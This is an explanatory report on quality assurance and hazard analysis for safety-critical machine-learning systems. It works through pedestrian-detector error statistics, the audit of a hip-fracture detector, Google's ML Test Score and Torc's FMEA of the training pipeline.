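# Quality Assurance and Hazard Analysis for Machine-Learning Safety

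## Accuracy, quality assurance, hazards and safety cases

In machine learning, a training procedure fits a program's behaviour to examples, so a programmer does not have to write out the rules. Such programs are now used to detect fractures in X-rays and pedestrians in car-camera images, where a mistake can injure someone. For years the usual evidence that a learned program was fit for use was its test score, the share of new examples it got right. Engineers in aviation, the process industries and car making have older ways of arguing that a machine is safe. Quality assurance means planned checks on how people make, test, release and maintain a system. Hazard analysis is a systematic procedure for listing the states in which a system could lead to harm, their causes, and the requirements that would prevent them. Much of the field's difficulty lies in working out how a test score bears on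 quality assurance or hazard analysis.

### Where an accuracy figure comes from

Most of the models in question come from supervised learning. Developers collect examples, say photographs of streets, and people attach the right answer, or label, to each. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which may number in the billions, to shrink a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels. A model can do very well on the pictures that shaped its parameters and badly on others, so developers divide the data. The training set fixes the parameters. With the validation set they compare versions of the model and choose settings. They keep the test set back until the end, and accuracy on these held-out pictures is their estimate of how the model will do on new ones. The estimate is good to the extent that the new pictures resemble the test set. (Safety engineers use "validation"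 differently, for the check that a finished system serves its purpose.)

Accuracy combines two kinds of error. For a pedestrian detector, a false positive is a report of a pedestrian who isn't there, and a false negative is a missed pedestrian. If 100 of 10,000 camera images contain a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99% even though its false negative rate is 100%. False positives can also be dangerous because they can cause needless hard braking, but this is a different danger, and records that merge the two can mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a monitor in a self-driving car that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. A log that recorded only "four failures"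 would be equally consistent with four missed interventions. They show that even an assessor who reads such a log cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

The false negative rate is also an average. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures with a pedestrian, 9,500 taken by day and 500 by night, and the detector misses 1% of the pedestrians by day and 30% by night. It misses 245 in total, a rate of only 2.45%. On a route where half the pedestrians appear after dark, the same detector would miss 15.5%.

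Training tends to produce this pattern. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning achieves a low overall error partly by giving up performance on rare cases to gain it on common ones. Its example is a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. Measuring performance on each subgroup separately, which practitioners call slice testing, exposes the problem, but only for subgroups that someone has labeled.

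### From errors to harm

An error rate measures how often a model is wrong, not whether people built the model and maintain it in a controlled way. If test pictures have leaked into the training set, or the version in the car differs from the version in the test report, the error rate does not describe the actual product. Quality assurance is meant to catch these problems. An error rate also does not separate the errors that hurt people from the ones that don't, so hazard analysis is needed to identify them.

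For example, Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a model that detects "No Entry" signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The surrounding software combines the model's results over twelve successive pictures and confirms a sign only when enough of them show one, so a single miss need not matter. If the model misses the sign in most of the twelve, the crew gets no warning. The pilots are still looking out of the window, however, so the safety assessment classes the loss of the alert as minor and tolerates it up to once per thousand flight hours. Pai derives the model's permitted miss rate per picture from a limit of this sort, whereas in ordinary machine-learning practice developers would report whatever rate they had achieved.

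The analysis behind such a limit is fairly standard. Engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each from its likelihood and severity, devise safeguards, turn these into requirements, build the system, test it against the requirements, and keep monitoring it in service. They stop adding safeguards when the remaining risk is tolerable. The tolerable level depends on the setting, and engineers cannot decide it without regulators and the public. Procedures for finding hazards include FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), HAZOP (the hazard and operability study), fault trees and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

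Machine-learning research has mostly not used these practices. According to the National Academies, researchers usually measure only a model's accuracy, and they test the model in isolation. The Academies' committee compares 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a public benchmark of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The gap is real, but the comparison is loose because the 97.0% is measured per photograph and the 10⁻⁹ is given without a unit. If the 10⁻⁹ means failures per hour, as aviation targets do, the two figures are on different scales. A camera taking ten pictures a second, for example, produces 36,000 an hour, most of them almost identical to the one before.

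The committee's conclusion still holds despite this objection. Better learning alone will not close the gap, so engineers have to design systems that reach the target even though the learned component cannot. The committee describes practice at the end of 2024 and focuses on physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid rather than chatbots.

### Software without a full specification

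Conventional software safety starts with somebody writing down what each component must do. Others then trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and review and test that code. A bug is a departure from the written requirements. Pai notes that aviation software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They require more rigorous development when a failure would have worse consequences, on the view that careful people can find and remove the mistakes.

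A pedestrian detector has no written specification. Its training examples in effect serve as one, and they can never cover every possible picture. The usual software checks can still find errors such as a division by zero in the program that runs the model. But Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that they are poorly suited to finding weaknesses in the trained model itself, such as those caused by a gap in the training data. A code reviewer can't find these weaknesses because no line of code is wrong. Mathematical proof does not solve the problem either, since according to the National Academies, current methods for verifying neural networks are orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use.

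Engineers can write down a set of constraints. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Burton recommends refining it until it states what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden the pedestrian can be, and how many misses in a row the rest of the system can tolerate. The requirement then becomes a contract that for every input that meets the assumptions A, the output must satisfy the guarantee G. Nobody can check this for every input, so in practice engineers require only that the guarantee holds with high enough probability.

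Talk of probability may seem odd for a program that always gives the same answer to the same picture. The chance lies in which pictures turn up. In Pai's formulation, the failure probability of a fixed model f is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over all inputs x for which f(x) is incorrect.

P(x) here is the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use. A model's failure rate therefore depends on this profile, and the same model will have one rate on dry suburban streets and another in snow. Burton adds that nobody can characterise the profile perfectly for something as complex as driving, so every measured failure rate approximates the one road users will experience.

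### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Car makers have divided the problem between two international standards. One of them, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error that stops the brake command from reaching the brakes. Its hazard analysis rates each dangerous event by severity, exposure and how well people could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous development must be. The premise is that the function would be safe if it worked as intended.

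For functions that depend on sensing the surroundings, that premise can fail. The second standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The camera and computer both work correctly, but the recognition is not good enough for that scene. The standard calls this a functional insufficiency, and it calls the circumstance that brings it out a triggering condition. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, such as a failure to provide for an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor's limited range. ISO 21448 defines the absence of unreasonable risk from these insufficiencies as the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

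The boundary between ISO 26262 and SOTIF is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers, but justifies a separate standard because they call for different measures. The distinction is still useful for learned models because most of their problems fall under SOTIF, where the developer cannot repair a defect and must instead improve the function or restrict its use.

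ISO 21448 also requires developers to define what would be safe enough, using acceptance criteria and validation targets. An acceptance criterion states the tolerable risk, for example one accident in a given number of kilometres. A validation target is a test result that would support the claim that the criterion is met, such as a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The required number of hours is worked out statistically, and it is only one part of the argument that the system is safe.

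### The safety case

*A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) defines a safety case as a written record that uses evidence to argue soundly and persuasively that a system is "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". The British Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), uses nearly the same wording. Because the argument is limited to a given application and environment, a safety case for a car on motorways by day does not show that the car is safe on country lanes at night.

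A minimal example, with invented numbers, needs four boxes. Many safety engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) sets out the notation's terms.

| Box | Term in the notation | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | By day, on city streets, the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians the car approaches. |
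| Argument | Strategy | If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a long series of encounters without a miss would be very unlikely. |
| Evidence | Solution | 30,000 test encounters, no miss. |
| Assumption | Assumption | The encounters are independent, the labels are correct, and the mix of situations matches the one in use. |

The claim in the table is about reliability. To support a claim of safety, the case needs another box, with a hazard analysis showing that 1 in 10,000 is low enough given the car's speed, brakes and other sensors. Real cases have many such layers, with the claim of one serving as evidence for the next. Bishop and Bloomfield also include the results of quality audits, since the test figures are only as trustworthy as the process that produced them. The drawing does not show how strong each link is. Herd and colleagues observe that the notation leaves both this and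 the weighing of conflicting evidence to expert judgment, and they propose a calculus of belief and uncertainty to replace some of that judgment.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

The figure of 30,000 follows from a short calculation. If the detector fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Developers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below p need a test that a detector with rate p would pass at most one time in twenty:

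(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The numerator is about −3.0, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n ≈ 3/p. For p = 1/10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact counts for larger rates: 29 clean trials for a bound of 0.10, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion runs for a 10⁻⁹ claim. If each run took an hour, that would be about 340,000 years of testing.

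These figures are minimums, because they assume no failures. A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 4.7/p trials. Making several claims also requires more trials, because a 95% bound for each of ten hazards does not give 95% confidence in all ten together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes this point about error limits in document reading. Dividing the permitted 5% equally among the ten hazards raises the number of trials needed for each from 3/p to about 5.3/p. Even without this correction, a developer who wants to make the 1-in-10,000 claim for each of twenty subgroups needs 30,000 clean trials in each subgroup.

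The assumptions cause more trouble than the arithmetic, and independence in particular fails easily. At ten pictures a second, 30,000 pictures are fifty minutes of video, with perhaps a few dozen pedestrians in them. The pedestrians are closer to being separate trials than the pictures are. The document-reading paper describes the same problem with pages from one bank statement, where assuming independence can materially understate the uncertainty.

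Correct labels are also hard to guarantee. If the person labelling a dark picture overlooks the same pedestrian as the model, the test counts the model's error as a success. Sometimes the right answer cannot be observed. Salako and Muhammad note that after a car has braked, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts must simulate what would have happened if it had not braked.

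Test sets seldom match the operational profile, which is the mix of situations in real use, and developers often collect extra difficult cases on purpose. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to correct for this by modelling how often each class of situation occurs in use and weighting the test results accordingly. With the miss rates from the earlier example, 1% by day and 30% by night, a profile with one night encounter in ten gives an overall miss rate of 3.9%, whatever the mix in the test set. The correction is only as good as the modelled frequencies, and it can't cover a situation that is missing from the tests because there are no results to weight.

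Since nobody can run three billion trials on a camera, designers turn to redundancy, and the National Academies suggest adding radar or lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) in case the camera fails. If the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss one in a million. But the same obstacle can cause both to fail, as when a parked van hides a child from both sensors. Without evidence of independence, the general bound that *R-BED* gives for dependent controls allows the joint failure rate to be as high as the smaller of the two individual rates, here one in 1,000.

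## Failure analysis of a hip-fracture detector

Doctors already read the X-rays taken in an emergency department, so a learned fracture detector could act as a second check. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from the first X-ray and need further scans, mostly because some fractures barely show. A late diagnosis can mean a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of death. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that was meant to reduce these delays and outscored five radiologists in testing. The researchers then audited its errors, and they knew of no earlier published audit of a medical AI system.

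### The reader study

The detector is a neural network with 172 layers. The researchers trained it on 45,786 X-ray images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Each image showed one hip, and 11% of the hips had a fracture. They set aside another 4,577 hips from emergency patients, with no patient appearing in both sets. The labels were unusually good because they combined radiology reports with later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 91.4% of the fractures in the second set. The researchers excluded 18,981 of the original 69,344 hip images because they showed metal implants.

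Thirteen doctors reviewed 200 fractures and 200 non-fractures drawn at random from the 4,577 hips. The main comparison was between the model and five radiologists who used diagnostic-quality screens. The model's area under the curve was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists.

For each image, the model produces a score between 0 and 1. A hospital needs a yes or a no, so developers choose a threshold, called the operating point, and treat any score above it as a fracture. Plotting the share of fractures found (the sensitivity) against the share of non-fractures wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold, produces a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fracture has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-fracture. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every fracture scores higher than every non-fracture.

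The researchers had fixed the threshold at 0.62 using the development data. At that threshold, the model found 95.5% of the fractures (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 99.5% of the non-fractures (its specificity). It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. The best radiologist had a sensitivity of 94.5% and missed eleven fractures, two more than the model.

The definition of a miss also favoured the model. The doctors could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture", or one of two intermediate grades that asked for further imaging. The researchers counted only "definitely fracture" as a positive, because they wanted to know how many follow-up scans the model might save. A radiologist who thought a fracture likely and asked for a scan therefore scored a miss. When the researchers also counted equivocal fracture answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985 (95%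 confidence interval 0.958 to 1.000, which includes the model's score). They note that this second count does not reflect clinical practice. But it is arguably more relevant if the hazard is a patient sent home with a broken hip, since a patient who gets a scan is not sent home undiagnosed. Neither count measures how well a doctor and the model would do together.

### A stable ranking and a shifted threshold

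The researchers next tested the model, without retraining, on X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. This set had only 40 fractures and 41 non-fractures. The AUC was 0.980 (0.931 to 1.000), not significantly different from the Adelaide result. But at the threshold of 0.62, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the model missed ten of the 40 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that this drop would make the system unusable at the new hospital.

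Restoring the sensitivity required lowering the threshold to 0.0001. At that threshold, the model detected 97.4% of the fractures (about 39 of the 40) and correctly classified 87.8% of the non-fractures (36 of the 41).

Simple counting shows how the AUC could survive this. The 40 fractures and 41 non-fractures make 1,640 possible pairs.

- Thirty fractures scored above 0.62 and no non-fracture did, so these fractures outscored all 41 non-fractures. That gives 30 × 41 = 1,230 correctly ordered pairs.
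- About nine more fractures scored between 0.0001 and 0.62. They outscored at least the 36 non-fractures below 0.0001, which gives another 9 × 36 = 324.

At least 1,554 of the 1,640 pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is at least about 0.95, even though a quarter of the fractures fall below the threshold. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so almost all the Stanford scores could shrink towards zero without changing it, while a fixed threshold would miss more and more fractures.

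The table shows how the shift could affect patients, assuming that 14% of hips are fractured, as in the full Adelaide test set. The first row uses the model's results on that set.

| Test and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed fractures per 1,000 hips | False alarms per 1,000 hips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 0.62 | 94.5% | 99.1% | 8 | 8 |
| Stanford, 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% | 35 | 0 |
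| Stanford, 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% | 4 | 105 |

The small sample does not account for the drop. The 95% interval for 30 successes out of 40 is roughly 59% to 87%, entirely below the Adelaide interval of 91.8% to 97.9% given in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022). The last row of the table is less reliable because the researchers chose and tested the new threshold on the same 81 images.

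In that thesis, Oakden-Rayner reports having no reasonable explanation for the shift, and writes that a model with a steady AUC would seem likely to have a fairly steady sensitivity too. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a 2026 article on the economics of medical AI, describes a similar pattern elsewhere, citing a study by Kopanitsa of four clinical AI systems in use. Their calibration (the match between a score and the real frequency of disease) worsened earlier and more consistently than their ability to rank patients. A hospital that monitors only the AUC could miss this kind of decay. To set its own threshold, a hospital needs local X-rays with reliable labels and enough fractures among them to estimate the miss rate.

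### How the audit works

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind the hip audit, adapted from a general framework for internal audits by Raji and colleagues. Liu and colleagues describe its aim as finding the worst mistake a system could make, rather than its best performance, which is the focus of ordinary evaluation. Unlike a one-off error, a failure mode recurs whenever the same conditions do. They also count a right answer reached for a bad reason as an error. For example, a model that diagnoses skin cancer from the surgeon's pen marks around a mole will fail on unmarked skin.

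Auditors begin with scoping, by writing down the model's intended use and intended impact. The hip model was meant to detect fractures at the top of the thigh bone. A detection would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team and, if necessary, further imaging. The hoped-for impact included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Auditors should also name any outcome so bad that it must never happen, comparable to surgery on the wrong limb.

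In the mapping stage, the auditors trace an X-ray's path through the hospital, from the scanner to the treatment decision, and note where the model is used. They ask what could go wrong before the image reaches the model, what would follow from a wrong output, and which existing checks might catch it. This begins the FMEA, in which they list the foreseeable failures with their causes and effects and decide which to examine first.

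They then collect the evidence, including the test data, earlier evaluations, a description of the training data, and the model itself or at least a way to run new cases through it. Liu and colleagues give the training images a low priority because errors on them reveal little about errors in use. The description of the training data is more useful, since it may show which kinds of patient are scarce.

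### Subgroups that nobody had labelled

Auditors start by testing subgroups they can name in advance. Some, such as age and sex, come from patient records. Others depend on the medical task, and someone may have to label the images again to find them. A radiologist on the hip study sorted the fractures by location and by how far the bone had moved.

Most of these results were reassuring. The model's AUC was at least 0.988 for both sexes and every age group. It did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. The researchers saw no obviously aberrant behaviour in any of the groups. Subtle fractures were the only listed subgroup in which the radiologists did better than the model, scoring 0.982 to its 0.964. Nine such fractures are too few to establish that the radiologists are better at finding them, but the result matters because fractures that barely show are the main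 reason for wanting a detector. The researchers could not test for differences by race or ethnicity because they had no data on either.

The more serious findings came from exploratory error analysis, in which an auditor looks at every error and asks what the cases have in common. A radiologist reviewed the model's ten errors and noticed abnormal bones in several of them. The team then searched all 400 images for similar cases and found six that showed either Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone, or a severely deformed femoral head. The model missed fractures in two of the six and raised a false alarm in a third, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% on the whole set.

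Six cases are too few to establish an error rate. With three errors in six cases, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 88%, and even that overstates the evidence, since the radiologist picked out the group because it contained errors. Liu and colleagues say that auditors should confirm such a finding in a larger sample. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply to the statistical objection that they were looking for possible dangers, not trying to prove an effect. That is a fair defence of the search, but a hospital still knows only that the model may be unreliable on abnormal bones, not how often it fails on them.

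In another error, the model missed a fracture that a doctor would find obvious because the broken parts had moved well out of place. The researchers looked at heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the model. It tended to rely on the inner edge of the bone, along a curve called Shenton's line that radiologists also use, and the maps rarely highlighted the outer edge, even where the break was plain to see. In the missed case, the displaced pieces formed a plausible unbroken curve, which may explain the error, but the researchers warn that such maps have known failings and that one error proves little.

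The subgroup AUCs could not have revealed this miss, because they were 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If the researchers compared each group with all 200 non-fractures, the missed fracture must have scored higher than nearly all of them but still below 0.62.

Medical researchers use the term hidden stratification when an average hides a weak subgroup, as it did with the pedestrians at night. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that finds collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 among those without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the drain, so it worked worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those whom doctors had already diagnosed.

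The last kind of test is adversarial. The auditor changes the input, or collects deliberately hard cases, to see what misleads the model. Other researchers tested a COVID-19 detector this way and found that the letters marking left and right on a chest X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead it.

### One row of the FMEA

Auditors rank the listed failures by giving each a risk priority number. *Strengthening care delivery with failure mode and effects analysis*, a guide from the insurer Coverys, describes the usual method. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores.

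The hip auditors scored each failure only on severity and occurrence, each from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, or an extreme loss of trust, and 1 meant no injury and no need to intervene. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. They dropped detection because the existing workflow would not easily catch most of the failures, so nearly every failure would have had the same detection score.

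One risk on their list, a false alarm on a deformed femur, is analyzed in the table. The failure and the action come from the audit, the effect follows from the intended use, and the scores are this report's estimates, based on the study's figures.

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The model reports a fracture in a deformed but unbroken femur. |
| Effect | The patient may face an unnecessary admission and further scans. |
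| Severity | 2: inconvenience and cost, with little chance of injury |
| Occurrence | 2: about once a month |
| Risk priority number | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Action | Monitor these cases, and exclude deformed femurs from the intended use if the failure mode is confirmed. |

The estimate of once a month is rough. The Adelaide archive holds about 17,600 emergency X-rays of the pelvis from eleven years, or four to five a day. These would supply about eight usable hips a day, seven of them unbroken. The model raised one false alarm on an abnormal bone among 200 non-fractures, and 0.5% of seven a day is about one a month. Likewise, its two misses on abnormal bones among 200 fractures correspond to about one every three months. If a missed fracture has a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 2, the product is 8, and the miss should rank above the false alarm.

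A well-known weakness of multiplying the scores is that failures of very different severity can rank equally. A failure that might kill someone, scored 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, gets 36. So does one that might cause a short delay, scored 3, 4 and 3. The hip audit's shorter scale has the same defect, giving a score of 4 to both a possible death once in six months (4 × 1) and a harmless nuisance several times a day (1 × 4).

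The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 4 is not twice as bad as a severity of 2, and a product of ranks has no unit. The direction of the detection score can also cause confusion. In Coverys' version, a 10 means that a failure is very hard to detect, whereas Liu and colleagues use detection to describe how effective the checks are, so a higher score is better. A team that multiplied detection scores defined this way would put its best-guarded failures at the top of the list.

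Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the risk priority number is arbitrary and does not measure safety, and they advise against setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. They see an FMEA as a way to start and guide critical thinking. It cannot establish that a system is acceptable or that the auditors have foreseen every risk, and they note that earlier users in hospitals had trouble with incomplete lists and with reproducing one another's results. The FMEA also sets no limit on the miss rate, whereas Pai's analysis set one for the taxiway signs. The hip study compares the model with radiologists but does not work out how many missed fractures a hospital could tolerate.

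### Acting on the findings

The audit ends with a reflection stage, in which the auditors reassess the risks and decide how to respond. Developers can retrain the model with more examples of the difficult cases, move the threshold or narrow the intended use. A hospital usually cannot alter the model, but it can add human review, exclude certain patients or stop using the model. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately withdraws the system.

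A new threshold would help at Stanford, and might have caught the displaced fracture in Adelaide. It would not fix the model's errors on abnormal bones, which included both missed fractures and a false alarm. A lower threshold might find the two missed fractures but would keep the false alarm, while a higher one might remove the false alarm but would still miss the fractures. Patients with abnormal bones can be excluded only if someone can recognise them before the model reads the X-ray. Liu and colleagues add that exclusion may leave some groups of patients with worse care.

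Developers can also include difficult cases from the start. Gao, Soh and colleagues (2023) built a hip-fracture model on more than 40,000 images and did not exclude implants, other diseases or poor-quality X-rays. They reported a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 96.3%. Both figures are lower than those from Adelaide, but they come from a broader range of patients. The two sets of results can't be compared directly because the test sets differ.

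### Audits in hospitals since 2022

In the University of Adelaide's account of the study, *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner says the risks "were only detected via audit". That is true of the failures on abnormal bones and the displaced fracture, but the ordinary test on outside data revealed the threshold problem. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists had by then recommended that each imaging practice appoint a radiologist to run regular audits. Liu and colleagues warned that few clinicians had the training to do so.

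Published results from hospitals that have carried out the full audit are hard to find. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a 2025 interview study, lists the method among the available frameworks. Parts of it appear in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists that includes case studies of misdiagnosis in children and of an audit of a collapsed-lung detector. In what appears to be a draft of that guidance, the College asked departments to compare results across patient groups and scanners, and to check whether the software keeps missing one type of disease.

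Some hospital teams now combine such monitoring with hazard analysis. *State of the AI*, a 2026 report on radiology models developed in-house, describes how each model has had its own plan since spring 2024 for checking performance and analysing risks and hazards. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a review of individual failures, modelled on meetings where doctors discuss cases that went wrong. Reviewers record what triggered the failure, how it happened, how it affected care and what correction is needed. Two clinicians independently classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 entries. This suggests that the categories are clear, but the method still needs testing on real failures in working hospitals.

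A clinical trial would measure the effect on patients directly. Oakden-Rayner's thesis describes earlier software for reading mammograms, which American clinics adopted widely in the 1990s and 2000s after good laboratory results. The software brought no clear benefit to patients and may have harmed some. The thesis presents audits as a way to reduce harm where a trial is unlikely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues said they intended to test the hip model in their own randomised trial.

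## Quality checks on data, training and release at Google and Torc

The hip-fracture audit began with a finished model, but many faults arise when people collect and label the data, train the model or release it, and a test score can miss them. Engineers at Google published a checklist for these stages in 2017. Torc, a company developing self-driving trucks, adapted FMEA to these stages in 2025, and European law will soon require many makers of high-risk AI to manage them. A sound process makes a bad model less likely, but it doesn't show how often the model will fail.

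### Google's ML Test Score

In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues list 28 tests, in four groups of seven, drawing on Google products such as its system for predicting clicks on advertisements. They compare training to compiling, which turns source code into a program that runs. In machine learning the source is both code and data, so the data need testing too.

| Group | Example of a test | Problem it can catch |
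|---|---|---|
| Data | Check inputs against written expectations, such as an adult height between one and ten feet. | Corrupt or wrongly scaled values |
| Model | Measure quality separately on important slices of the data, such as countries. | A sharp drop in one country behind a better overall average |
| Infrastructure | Give a new model a small share of live traffic first. | A model that fails on the live servers |
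| Monitoring | Compare the input values computed for training with those computed in use. | Training/serving skew |

Training/serving skew is a difference between the features a model learned from and those it receives in live use. Features are the values that a program computes from raw data and feeds to the model. Often one program computes them for training and a different, faster one computes them in live use, and the two can disagree. A held-out test would not reveal this if the training program had also prepared the test data.

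A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. It can earn up to seven points in each of four groups of tests, and its final score is the lowest of the four totals. A team with 6 for data, 5 for the model, 4 for infrastructure and 1.5 for monitoring therefore scores 1.5, and more work on its data would not raise that score. Breck and colleagues describe a score above 2 and up to 3 as reasonably tested, one above 3 and up to 5 as appropriate for mission-critical systems, and anything higher as exceptional.

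Thirty-six Google teams were interviewed about the tests. Each test was in place at no more than 80% of the teams, although most of the tests had seen some use by at least half the teams. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that created its features had no tests. Another, running a worldwide service, realised that it had no way to notice bad predictions confined to a single country. Several had assumed that a larger system, which supplied their data or delivered their predictions, would catch any problem.

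The check for skew was perhaps the most important test and one of the least used, even though skew had caused failures in many products. Teams that tried new models on a small share of traffic usually did so because their release software made it easy. One team without such software had done it once and found it too painful to repeat.

The interviews are good evidence that a checklist can expose gaps, even in expert teams, but not that systems with higher scores fail less often. Breck and colleagues calibrated the score bands against a number of Google systems and found that the bands matched people's general impressions, but they published no comparison with later failures. Every test also counts the same, however much harm skipping it could cause, whereas a safety analysis has to rank failures by their consequences. A team could skip the skew check, automate the other six monitoring tests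 and still reach the top band.

### Torc's FMEA of the training pipeline

Manufacturers use process FMEA to find ways each step of production could fail. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, a 2025 paper by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies it to machine learning by treating the model as the product of an eleven-step pipeline. Most of the team works at Torc, but Seifert works at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. In Torc's webinar *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* later that year, Schmitt summed up the premise as "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model".

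The paper describes several failures at each step. The table gives one per step, with its effect and the control the paper assigns to it.

| Step | Failure | Effect on the model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request omits data the task needs. | Incomplete training set | Define the problem clearly. |
| 2. Collect data | Collection takes too long. | Training on outdated conditions, such as the wrong season | Set limits on place, season and time of day. |
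| 3. Ingest data | Data arrive incomplete. | Biased or incorrect model | Automate the transfer. |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data get through. | Erroneous training and predictions | Check format and type automatically. |
| 5. Preprocess data | Staff handle missing values badly. | Bias | Standardise data cleaning. |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely. | Poor results on new data | Train and test on different portions of the data in turn (cross-validation). |
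| 7. Tune model | Nobody evaluates the tuned model properly. | Poor results on new data | Use a separate validation set. |
| 8. Analyze model | The team relies on one metric. | Hidden weaknesses | Use several metrics. |
| 9. Deploy model | The model goes on learning after release. | Untested behaviour | Turn off learning in use. |
| 10. Validate model | The test set is unrepresentative. | False confidence in the model | Test in real conditions. |
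| 11. Analyze model feedback | No results come back from the field. | Unnoticed decline | Monitor for changes and track safety indicators. |

A team records each failure as a row in a template. In the paper's example, from step 5, the guide word (a prompt for thinking of possible failures) is "missing". The failure mode is insufficient data processing, the cause is poor handling of missing values, and the control is a standard cleaning procedure. Other columns are for the effect on the larger system, the person responsible, and the severity, occurrence and detection scores that make up the risk priority number.

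Schmitt and colleagues filled in the template's steps, failure modes, causes and controls in advance. The team using it has to supply the scores and the effect on the vehicle. The presenters explained at the webinar that the severity score comes from an FMEA of the whole system. The template therefore lists things that can go wrong in training, but the team must work out which of them could injure someone.

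Some of the controls are poorly matched to the failures they address. For inadequate feature engineering, the paper recommends documenting every transformation of the data, which would help someone trace the fault later but would not prevent it. For a badly chosen learning algorithm, it recommends automatically tuning the settings, but the algorithm may still be wrong after tuning. At the webinar, Schmitt suggested a better control, which was to train two or three candidate models and compare them. A team that used the paper's list only as a checklist could complete every item without preventing either failure.

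### A missing label, from the recording to the road

A hypothetical example shows what the method can add. A truck's camera records people at night standing beside broken-down cars that partly hide them. The labelling instructions are vague about partly hidden people, so annotators leave most of them unlabelled.

Labelling is not one of the eleven steps, so a team using the template would do well to add a row for it. The paper deals with faulty labels under preprocessing, where it mentions a cleaning technique from healthcare. The automatic format check in step 4 would not catch a missing label, because the picture would still be in the correct format. A comparison with lidar might catch it. The paper recommends cross-checking sensors to find misaligned data, and the same check could flag a solid object that has no label.

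If nobody notices the missing labels, the training algorithm counts each correct report of one of these people as a false positive and adjusts the parameters to make such reports less likely. Cross-validation gives consistent results because every portion of the data has the same gap. In step 8, the faulty labels hide the model's misses. The paper's advice to validate on an independent data set works only if the second set of annotators had better instructions, because otherwise the new labels repeat the same error.

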